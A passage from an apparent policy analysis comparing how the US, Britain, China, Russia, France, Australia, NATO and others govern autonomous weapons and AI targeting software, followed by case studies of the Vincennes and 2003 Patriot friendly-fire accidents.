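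The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop would satisfy that definition. An analyst who reads the results the next morning and adjusts the software would arguably satisfy it too, although the correction would come too late to protect anyone hit overnight.

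The memorandum also makes commanders accountable "at every level of command". In context, this refers to obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, which mainly concern Americans at home. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", so the rule on human judgment over the use of force still comes from Directive 3000.09.

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update that directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending when Just Security published its analysis on 24 July. No new text was public by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department has changed the definitions, the reviews or the exemptions. The department may have finished an update without releasing it, in which case Hegseth would have had to explain the changes to the defence committees under the 30-day rule.

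The order only roughly describes what an update would contain. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which begins with faster adoption. Officials could meet both requirements by shortening the reviews, exempting more weapons, or bringing targeting software under the directive, as CSIS suggests. Annual review also makes the rules easier to tighten or loosen than before, when the department took just over ten years to revise the 2012 version.

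### Where the report about targeting doctrine came from

Joint doctrine sets out how the US services fight together, and commanders normally follow it unless circumstances justify an exception. The June 2026 reports of a doctrine under which AI could initiate an action originated with Bloomberg, and the claims became stronger as other outlets repeated them. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), from the Russian tabloid Life.ru, credits Bloomberg, but its headline says the Pentagon "will entrust" AI with choosing targets in future wars. Sputnik relayed more cautious wording, which says only that AI may later initiate actions under human control.

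"Initiate" could mean that the software opens a file on the truck, sends a second drone to look at it or fires at it. The first two would speed up decision support. If the software selected the truck and fired without waiting for an operator, it would be part of an autonomous weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would require both senior approvals unless an exemption or waiver applied. New doctrine does not remove that requirement. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of action the Pentagon's planners have in mind unless the Pentagon publishes the text.

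### A new command for drones

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is meant to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities", including powers over purchasing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memorandum of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. The new command needs legislation, and the officials in charge are due to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. They wrote that if Congress does not pass a law, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

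The new command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons quickly. It doesn't mention who approves strikes, and the existing directive would still apply to the command. The directive requires the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit autonomous weapons for senior approval. If the new command gains similar purchasing powers, an update should add its commander to that list.

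A single headquarters could improve oversight by training all drone operators to one standard and collecting the failure reports that the services now keep separately. The danger is that the people under pressure to field drones quickly would also decide how much training and testing is enough. The effect on oversight will depend partly on whether testers outside the command have enough staff to check its work.

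### Fewer people to check

Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic testing and judges whether weapons under that office's supervision meet them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying a review had found redundant functions. The smaller office could still put autonomous weapons first, but it would have less time for other work or have to rely more on tests that the services run on their own weapons.

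US newspapers reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon was also moving to close its offices for reducing and investigating civilian harm. Congress had established one of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, by law, so the department could cut its staff more easily than abolish it. These offices matter for AI because a military that does not investigate its strikes is less likely to learn how often its software is wrong.

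The department's Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department test and govern AI, is short of people too. By February 2026 it had filled three of the ten posts it was allowed to fill, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which draws on the GAO report. The department told auditors it was unlikely to fill the rest. It later agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage, but had not acted on it by 22 October.

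The shortage affects weapons as well as office software. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan, which contains 64 lines of work. Citing the audit, Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that 29 of them were unfinished in April 2026. The department had completed about 55 percent, short of its target of 76 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025. Senior reviewers must therefore check weapons against a plan that the department has only partly carried out. GAO also found that officials had counted finished tasks without measuring whether AI systems had become more trustworthy.

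GAO asked ten officials about ten AI projects, some of which help to identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, as careful teams should. More troublingly, four said their project's requirements did not match the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. NPR quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, on the status of the tenets: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

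The AI office as a whole has also lost rank. It used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary also set up the Barrier Removal Board and is one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before development. One person is thus responsible for speeding up AI, supervising the office that promotes its responsible use, and helping decide whether a weapon is fit to develop, though the other two approvers can still refuse.

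### Rules, capacity and tone

In NSPM-11, Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents for keeping good tools from troops. Hegseth likewise says that staffing and committee cycles of months or years are unacceptable in a race. Trump adds that rivals deploy autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum's safeguard is "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" from voters through civilian leaders to the people who carry out a mission.

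If committees take a year to review a better missile defence, crews go without it for that year. Delaying a more accurate classifier can also do harm, because it could spare civilians as well as soldiers. The chain of command gives investigators someone to hold responsible, but it does not give an officer more time or a second camera. A commander who is accountable for a weapon still depends on testers to learn when it fails.

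The US privacy group EPIC criticizes NSPM-11 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is also critical, describing a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. GAO questions whether governance and adoption need to conflict. It notes that the department devised Responsible AI partly to speed up adoption, because soldiers adopt a system more readily when they trust it.

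Both sides sometimes treat a change in tone as a change in law. Sorting the measures by what they changed gives a more mixed result.

| Measure | What it altered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 revision | Rules, slightly | It widened an exemption, but added a working group and ethical principles |
| Barrier Removal Board | Rules | It can waive requirements that are not in statute |
| Rest of the January 2026 strategy | Mostly tone | It sets priorities and deadlines but leaves the weapon approvals alone |
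| NSPM-11 | Rules for AI generally | It removed the 2024 limits; its effect on Directive 3000.09 depends on the update |
| Targeting doctrine | Tone, on the reported wording | People still initiate actions under present rules |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Capacity to build weapons | Its reported mission covers production and use, not review |
| Staff cuts and vacancies | Capacity to enforce rules | Fewer people test weapons, study civilian harm or support the AI plan |

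The loss of testing capacity is the most serious of these for a country that controls its weapons in advance. If US policy required an officer to approve every target, that officer would still provide a second check, however hurried, when testing was weaker. An autonomous weapon may have no such officer. The three officials who approve the truck-hunting drone would sign the same form as in 2023, but because the testing office has half as many people, they may know less about when the drone mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher.

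## How other states' written policies compare

Few armed forces publish as much about autonomous weapons as the United States does. Britain and Australia have written rules for their own defence staff. China and Russia have mainly published papers arguing for what every country should accept. They wrote these for the CCW, the UN convention under which the main talks on autonomous weapons take place. France distinguishes between two kinds of lethal weapon, and NATO has agreed principles for AI in general.

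We can compare these documents by asking what standard of human involvement each sets, whether it covers software that only recommends targets, who approves a system, whether the policy is binding, and what has changed since the start of 2025.

| State or body | Standard | Covers decision support? | Who approves | Does it bind? | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | No | Three senior officials, for some autonomous weapons | Yes, as a department rule with waivers | Update ordered in June 2026, no public text |
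| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Yes | Depends on the risk, up to ministers | Yes, for defence staff, with exceptions | Ministers are re-examining it |
| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | No | No separate procedure named | Political commitment | None known |
| China | Ban on weapons with five features; human control of the rest | No | Each state decides | No, a negotiating position | A 2025 paper backs the CCW |
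| Russia | Human control in forms each state chooses | No | Each state decides | No, a negotiating position | None known |
| Australia | Human judgement and a named accountable officer | Yes | The accountable officer, after any legal review | Yes, as defence policy | New policy in March 2026 |
| NATO | Appropriate levels of judgment and care | Yes | Each member | Political commitment | None known |
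| Japan | No lethal weapons without human involvement | In part | Defence ministry, for riskier projects | Ministry guidelines | New guidelines in June 2025 |
| South Korea | Shared 2022 principles on the laws of war | No | Each state decides | No | Civilian AI law of 2026 exempts defence |
| India | Tests of trustworthiness | Yes | Not set by the principles | Guidelines | None known |
| Turkey | NATO's principles | Yes, through NATO | National authorities | Political commitment | None known |

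British officials must follow the compulsory steps in the defence ministry's directive. Chinese and Russian working papers are not binding, so either government can depart from its own papers without breaking a rule. The laws of war bind all of these states regardless of their AI policies.

### China's five conditions

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes that a treaty ban unacceptable autonomous weapons and that states regulate acceptable ones. It defines an unacceptable weapon as one with five features. China proposed almost the same list in 2018, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*.

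Lethality means that the weapon has a sufficient charge, or other sufficient means, to kill, so a drone that only jams radios falls outside the ban. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* recounts that Canada questioned this emphasis in the 2022 talks because it could leave room for non-lethal autonomous weapons. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI avoids the word "lethal", arguing that lethality depends on how people use a weapon, not on its design.

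Autonomy means that nobody intervenes or exercises control during the entire task. A drone that searches an area for rocket trucks and attacks one without human approval seems to meet this condition. But if an operator redirects it once on the way, its maker could argue that this intervention means the condition no longer applies.

"Impossibility of termination" means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon with a working abort command therefore falls outside the ban. China does not say whether the ban covers a weapon whose abort command fails when the enemy jams the link.

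Indiscriminate killing means that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A drone that attacks only objects shaped like a rocket truck does not meet this condition, even if it often mistakes farm lorries for rocket trucks. The laws of war forbid weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military target, so this condition largely limits the ban to weapons that are already illegal.

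Evolution means the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. Armed forces already have a good reason to avoid such a weapon, because its behavior would no longer match what they saw when they tested it before fielding.

The proposed ban covers only weapons with "all of the five characteristics". Four invented weapons illustrate how little that leaves.

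| Weapon | Features it lacks | Banned? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck-hunting drone with an abort command | Impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing, evolution | No |
| The same drone without an abort command | Indiscriminate killing, evolution | No |
| Drone that kills everyone it detects and has no abort command | Evolution | No |
| The same killer drone, with software that teaches itself unexpected new abilities | None | Yes |

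Using the third weapon would be a war crime under existing law, but the new ban would not cover it. China says its list is "not limited to" these five features and invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But adding features would narrow the ban further if a weapon had to have all of them to be banned.

China's definition of an acceptable weapon is much stricter. The weapon must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the legal duties to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. The truck-hunting drone without an abort command does not meet this definition either, so it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable. The United States could field the same drone after two senior reviews. China would have a tougher rule than the United States if it enforced its definition of "acceptable",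 but under the paper, each country would decide on its own measures for these weapons, and only the narrow ban would become international law.

China defends this narrow scope by arguing that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence and the peaceful use of technology. It also sees no humanitarian concern where autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain", such as in reconnaissance drones. But the officer who approves a strike may see the target only in images from such a drone.

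China's later papers cover broader themes. In a November 2022 position paper, China warned that misuse of AI could undermine human dignity and violate human rights, according to China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022). China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW "irreplaceable" for dealing with indiscriminate weapons and a crucial platform for the talks on autonomous weapons. The CCW decides by consensus, so China can block any definition wider than its own.

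Chinese military writers disagree about how long people can stay in command. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an American study of their work, found that some expected combat to become too fast for human thought. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts who were more worried that technical problems could keep China from exploiting military AI. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), by civilian academics at Fudan University, argues that faster processing does not necessarily produce sounder judgement in a crisis, and that rules on military AI should address how states preserve human judgement. None of these writers sets policy, and the Chinese army answers to the Communist Party, whose leaders may have their own reasons for not delegating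 command to software.

### Russia and the claim that existing law is enough

Russia set out its view in a 2022 paper on how international law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, which UNIDIR covers in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Russia argues that the laws of war apply to every weapon, including autonomous ones, and so need no adaptation. It rejects "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no legal content. It accepts that people should control these weapons, but wants each state to choose the form of control.

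The policy describes fairly conventional forms of control. A state can make the weapon more reliable, restrict its targets, limit where and for how long it operates, and ensure that an operator or a "higher-level control system" can intervene or switch it off. Including the control system is significant because it could itself be a machine.

Many of these controls also appear in Directive 3000.09. The Russian position is weaker because Russia has published no procedure for applying them. If a Russian company proposed the truck-hunting drone, an outsider could not learn from any published document which officials had to review it, what tests it had to pass or what would count as too wide an area.

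Russia's papers also define autonomous weapons narrowly, as fully autonomous uncrewed systems "other than ordnance". Ordnance includes munitions, so a drone that destroys itself when it hits a truck may not count as an autonomous weapon, regardless of how it chose the truck. A reusable drone that bombs the same truck and flies home might count.

The claim that existing law is enough has some merit, but the law covers the attack itself and leaves much of the preparation open. A commander who sends a drone to attack a crowded market commits a crime whether a person or a program selects the targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. But the law does not specify how long an officer should look at a recommendation, or how many square kilometres a drone may search alone. States that agree on the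 law can therefore set very different limits, and under the Russian approach nobody outside the country could check which limits Russia had chosen. The legal reviews do not solve this problem, because states rarely publish them and the United States, India and Turkey have not joined the protocol.

Vladimir Putin has also said that the final decision must rest with a person, according to *UK needs autonomous killer weapons* (2026), an anonymous blog post and a weak source. Even if the report is accurate, his statement does not specify whether launching a drone counts as the final decision or whether someone must also approve its attack on a target such as a truck.

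### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

In June 2022 the British defence ministry said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, campaigners at Article 36 welcomed the government's recognition of a limit but thought it lacked detail. That September a member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry would explain the phrase to officers who needed to know which weapons and practices were acceptable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to a Lords committee found British officials oddly reluctant to define autonomous weapons but thought the ministry's phrase might gain support abroad if someone defined it.

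The UK Ministry of Defence has published the fullest of these policies, the directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It aims for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", which can take place at any stage from design to use. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Michael Boardman and David McNeish of Britain's defence laboratory, takes the same approach. Britain has therefore adopted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" without promising that a person will approve each strike.

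JSP 936 goes further than Directive 3000.09 in one important respect by covering decision support. Suppose a team wants software that finds rocket trucks in drone video and recommends which to strike. The team must assess the ethical risks at the outset, state where people are involved, and name who is accountable in each setting where it will be used. If the army wants to move the software from open desert to a town, the team must examine the human role again.

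Riskier projects need more senior approval. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A ministry-wide body handles major risks, and the part of the ministry running the project handles lower ones. AI that helps to apply force merits "special attention", and the project team must refer it to a central AI unit if the ethical risk is high enough.

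One weakness of the rating method is that it measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that counts careful review by an officer as a safeguard might lower its rating from severe to moderate, and the project would then not need the more senior approval. If the software later sends those officers ten times as many recommendations, the safeguard no longer works as the team assumed. The directive requires a new assessment when changes in a project's scope or outputs suggest that the risk has changed. A careful team would therefore catch the problem, but one under pressure might treat the extra recommendations as a success.

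The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Staff "must" take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, but they only "should" identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator. A second source would reveal an error such as mistaking drainpipes on a truck for rockets. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the added risk. The ministry's covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

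JSP 936 does not list forbidden systems. The ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and that good design can probably make most concepts acceptable. James Cartlidge, a defence minister, was more categorical in 2023, telling Parliament that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", according to Forces News.

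The current British government is less definite. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said in May 2026 that there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Some officials want to make human involvement optional. Other NATO countries are debating similar changes, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

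How much this would change depends on which rule ministers have in mind. If they mean human approval of each target, the written policy never clearly required it, so they would mainly be stating explicitly what the policy already left possible. Removing "context-appropriate human involvement" would go much further, because the British standard also covers limits that people set before launch. The idea of adjusting control to suit the tempo of a fight dates back to at least 2018 in Britain, when a concept note called the ability to vary operators' control a "fundamental enabler to tempo" (quoted in Bode, 2025, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*).

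The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) promises new policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI. It also commits £1.8 billion over four years to a Digital Targeting Web, which will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons so that British forces can strike faster. Another £100 million goes to a taskforce whose projects include AI-enabled swarms. The taskforce has "permissions and operating freedoms" to deliver at the speed of development. The plan does not list any exceptions to JSP 936 among those freedoms.

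### France's line between full and partial autonomy

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepts partially autonomous ones. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, including those for engaging targets, beyond the framework people set for it, and can act without military command assessing the situation. The committee thought France should renounce these weapons, but it accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders define their tasks and limits and remain responsible for them.

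The truck-hunting drone would be partially autonomous under this test. It picks the truck itself, but a commander has set the type of target, the area and the time, and the drone cannot change them. Under the US directive, the same drone is autonomous. A French minister who promises never to use "fully autonomous" weapons and an American official who approves an "autonomous" one could therefore be talking about the same drone.

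France took the distinction to the CCW in a 2022 paper submitted with Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, according to Reaching Critical Will. The seven states proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other lethal weapons with autonomous functions.

This resembles the Chinese plan and has the same drawback. Few generals would want the weapons that either one bans, because a weapon that does not obey its commander is useless to an army as well as dangerous. But the French category is wider. It would cover a drone that rewrote its own targeting rules, even if the drone had an abort command and never hit a civilian, whereas the Chinese ban would not. The seven states also want international rules for the weapons that remain legal, including appropriate human control, while China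 leaves those rules to each country.

The limit applies to lethal weapons, so it does not cover software that recommends targets but does not fire. The EU's AI Act does not cover such software either, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

### Australia, NATO and four other states

Australia has the newest of the detailed policies. Its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) applies to nearly all defence uses of AI, including decision support, though Australia's signals intelligence agency follows its own framework. An identifiable official, called the accountable officer, is responsible for each system at each stage of its life. When a system passes from buyers to users, staff must document the transfer, and the outgoing accountable officer must tell the incoming one about the system's risks and limits.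 Staff must seek early legal advice on whether a weapon needs a formal review.

The accountable officer also chooses the "control model", or how people and machines share control. The policy's examples range from a person in the loop to "Machine-Machine-Teaming", and it does not rule out any of them for lethal force. The policy makes the accountable person easy to identify but does not specify how much control over a strike that person must keep.

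An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website, describes a scenario in which an ally's model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. No published Australian doctrine specifies whether the commander should apply the ally's standard or Australia's. The article argues that, in practice, Australian commanders use whatever standard the ally has built into the tool. A country's own policy may therefore have less influence over a strike than the standards of the country that supplied the software.

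NATO adopted principles in 2021 to reduce such differences. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability for users to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They apply to AI in general, including targeting software, but each member decides how to carry them out. Turkey, a large exporter of armed drones, does not appear to have published a comparable policy of its own. The principles it accepted as a NATO member are its clearest public standard.

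Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research on equipment that uses AI. The ministry sorts projects by risk and puts the riskier ones through legal, policy and technical reviews. A project for a lethal weapon that works without any human involvement should not pass. This is firmer than the American rule on paper, but its effect depends on whether a commander's decision to launch counts as human involvement.

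Japan and South Korea joined Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States in proposing a set of principles and good practices to the CCW in 2022, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The six states meant the proposal to strengthen the application of existing law and did not propose a new treaty. South Korea's civilian AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts AI used only for defence or national security, so it adds no binding limit on such systems.

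India published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, and they do not include human control. A program could score well on all five and still leave an officer only seconds to refuse a strike, though good testing can reduce the number of wrong strikes.

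### Different words and different rules

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the British standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" and the NATO standard of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" differ mainly in wording. Each lets the human role vary with the circumstances, and none requires a person to approve every strike. The Cove calls the three standards "siblings". The same weapon can also be "partially autonomous" under French policy and "autonomous" under American policy.

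The substance of these policies is easier to compare if we apply each one to the same case. Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend an hour searching ten square kilometres for rocket trucks. Its software cannot change during the mission, and nobody can contact it after launch.

| Policy | What happens to the drone |
|---|---|
| United States | It is autonomous and needs senior approval twice |
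| Britain | It needs a risk assessment and an account of where people are involved |
| France | It is partially autonomous and permissible within the commander's limits |
| China | It is not "unacceptable", but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it |
| Russia | It may fall outside the definition if it destroys itself on impact |
| Australia | It needs legal advice, and the accountable officer must choose a suitable control model |
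| Japan | It passes only if the launch decision counts as human involvement |

None of these policies clearly forbids the drone. They differ in how many people must examine it first and in whether anyone outside the project has to agree.

The results change if the drone only films the truck and software recommends the strike to an officer. British, Australian and NATO principles or rules cover this case, but the US directive, the French line, and the Chinese and Russian papers do not, although some of these states have other guidance on AI. This is probably the most important substantive difference, because an officer with too many recommendations to check is a more ordinary problem than a weapon that rewrites its own rules. But none of the published policies sets a minimum time for review or a maximum number of recommendations per person.

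*Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2022) reported that states increasingly agreed on many aspects of human control but were still split over whether the rules should be binding or voluntary. A voluntary rule can still work if a ministry enforces it on its own staff, but a government can usually drop it without asking anyone else.

### What a published policy cannot show

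A detailed policy may reflect careful oversight, or only a ministry that publishes a lot. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page for British military AI developers, Britain has withheld the second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. The toolkit may contain strict limits on targeting software, or none. China may have demanding internal rules for its army that it has never released, so its silence does not prove that Chinese officers exercise less control than American ones.

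Open governments are also easier to criticise. A public auditor has reported how far the Pentagon has fallen behind on responsible AI. Nobody publishes such an audit of the Russian or Chinese armed forces, so comparing known failures would make the United States look worse than countries that disclose nothing.

Britain falls somewhere in between. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticises secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors, and *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. The ministry's AI policy, JSP 936, requires AI to be demonstrably reliable, but the ministry cannot fully demonstrate this for targeting software without recording whom its strikes have hurt.

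A written policy also cannot show what the approving officer does in practice. For example, Israel's stated policy cannot settle the dispute over how long Israeli officers spent on each recommended target.

Flexible standards make trends especially hard to see. Suppose a British officer reviews 20 recommendations a day in 2024 and 1,000 a day in 2027. The ministry could describe both arrangements as "context-appropriate human involvement", arguing that the threat had grown. The policy's wording would stay the same, even though the officer would have 98 percent less time for each decision.

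## What air-defence accidents showed

Air defences have the longest record of officially investigated accidents of any automated weapons. The Phalanx gun entered service in 1980 and the Patriot missile battery in the mid-1980s. In 1988 an American crew misread correct data and shot down an airliner. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft that the Patriot software had labelled as missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites these accidents, among other evidence, to argue that armed forces gradually lowered the standard of human control without openly deciding to.

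### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus service to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many targets by radar and displays them to the crew. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the crew had to do so. Captain Rogers gave the order to fire, so a person was in the loop. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the aircraft was first detected. He had learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision,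 and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within ten miles.

The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. Ships and aircraft use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio query prompts a coded reply. An operator received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. But he had aimed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the equipment did not follow the airliner unless he moved the setting by hand, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship received that code only once.

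The second mistake was an operator's report, in the last half minute or so before the decision, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own console would have shown it climbing steadily, and it was above 13,000 feet when Rogers gave the order. Rogers's large screens could not show altitude in real time. The officer advising him on air threats had the correct figure on a small read-out in front of him, but passed on the report without looking. Recordings from the ship confirmed that the sensor data were accurate. Medical experts suggested that the operator, who was tired, under stress and convinced that he was tracking a fighter, had rejected data that did not fit.

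Aegis's confusing reassignment of track numbers may also have contributed. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of track 4474, but by then the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet and relabelled the airliner 4131. The airliner was flying at about 360 knots.

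A nearby frigate, the Sides, had no Aegis system, but its captain correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing gradually and he saw no fighter radar signals. He assumed that the Vincennes had better information, so he did not pass on his assessment.

The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true height. He held Iran mainly responsible, found no culpable conduct on the ship and recommended withdrawing the censure, and the secretary of defence agreed to the withdrawal. Crowe also recommended redesigning the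 displays, including a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

The Vincennes is a better example of the gap between formal and effective oversight than of software taking over a decision. Rogers had the authority to hold fire, and the ship had correct data, but the data did not reach him in a form he could use in the time he had.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

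Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen. They had about one minute to decide and followed their rules for self-defence, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

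Here, unlike on the Vincennes, the software was wrong. It classified objects by flight path and other characteristics, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

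The crew also had few other sources to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

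It is less clear how automated the launch was. The British board lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, but says that the crew launched the missile. Bode and Watts say that during the war US forces used Patriot in automatic mode, in which it can fire without further human action once an operator has set it to "ready". The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the operating protocol "largely automatic".

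On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is secret, and the public summary does not include how much time that crew had to decide. In a third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The US Army said nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board identified three main failings. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system worked very badly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles.

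The number of friendly aircraft matters even if the software is very accurate. Suppose it detects every missile but mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. The error rate and the heavy attack below are invented.

| | Iraq in 2003 | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 900 |
| False alarms | About 4 | About 4 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 31% | 0.5% |

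A crew that fired at every alarm would almost always be right in the heavy attack but wrong nearly a third of the time in Iraq. Patriot units actually shot down two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,500 sorties, but these made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The share of engagements is more useful than the rate per sortie to a crew deciding whether to trust the screen.

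The Army had also let its officers lose some of the skills they needed to question the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". Bode and Watts link the Army's confidence partly to Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Officials said it had destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its success rate below 9 percent.

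### How practice can set a standard

To look for a wider pattern, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons that protect a ship or base, 11 defend a larger area and six are designed to stop ballistic missiles. The sample covers the main producing countries and the period since the 1970s. It includes weapons that many people consider unproblematic, such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, as well as types involved in airliner disasters.

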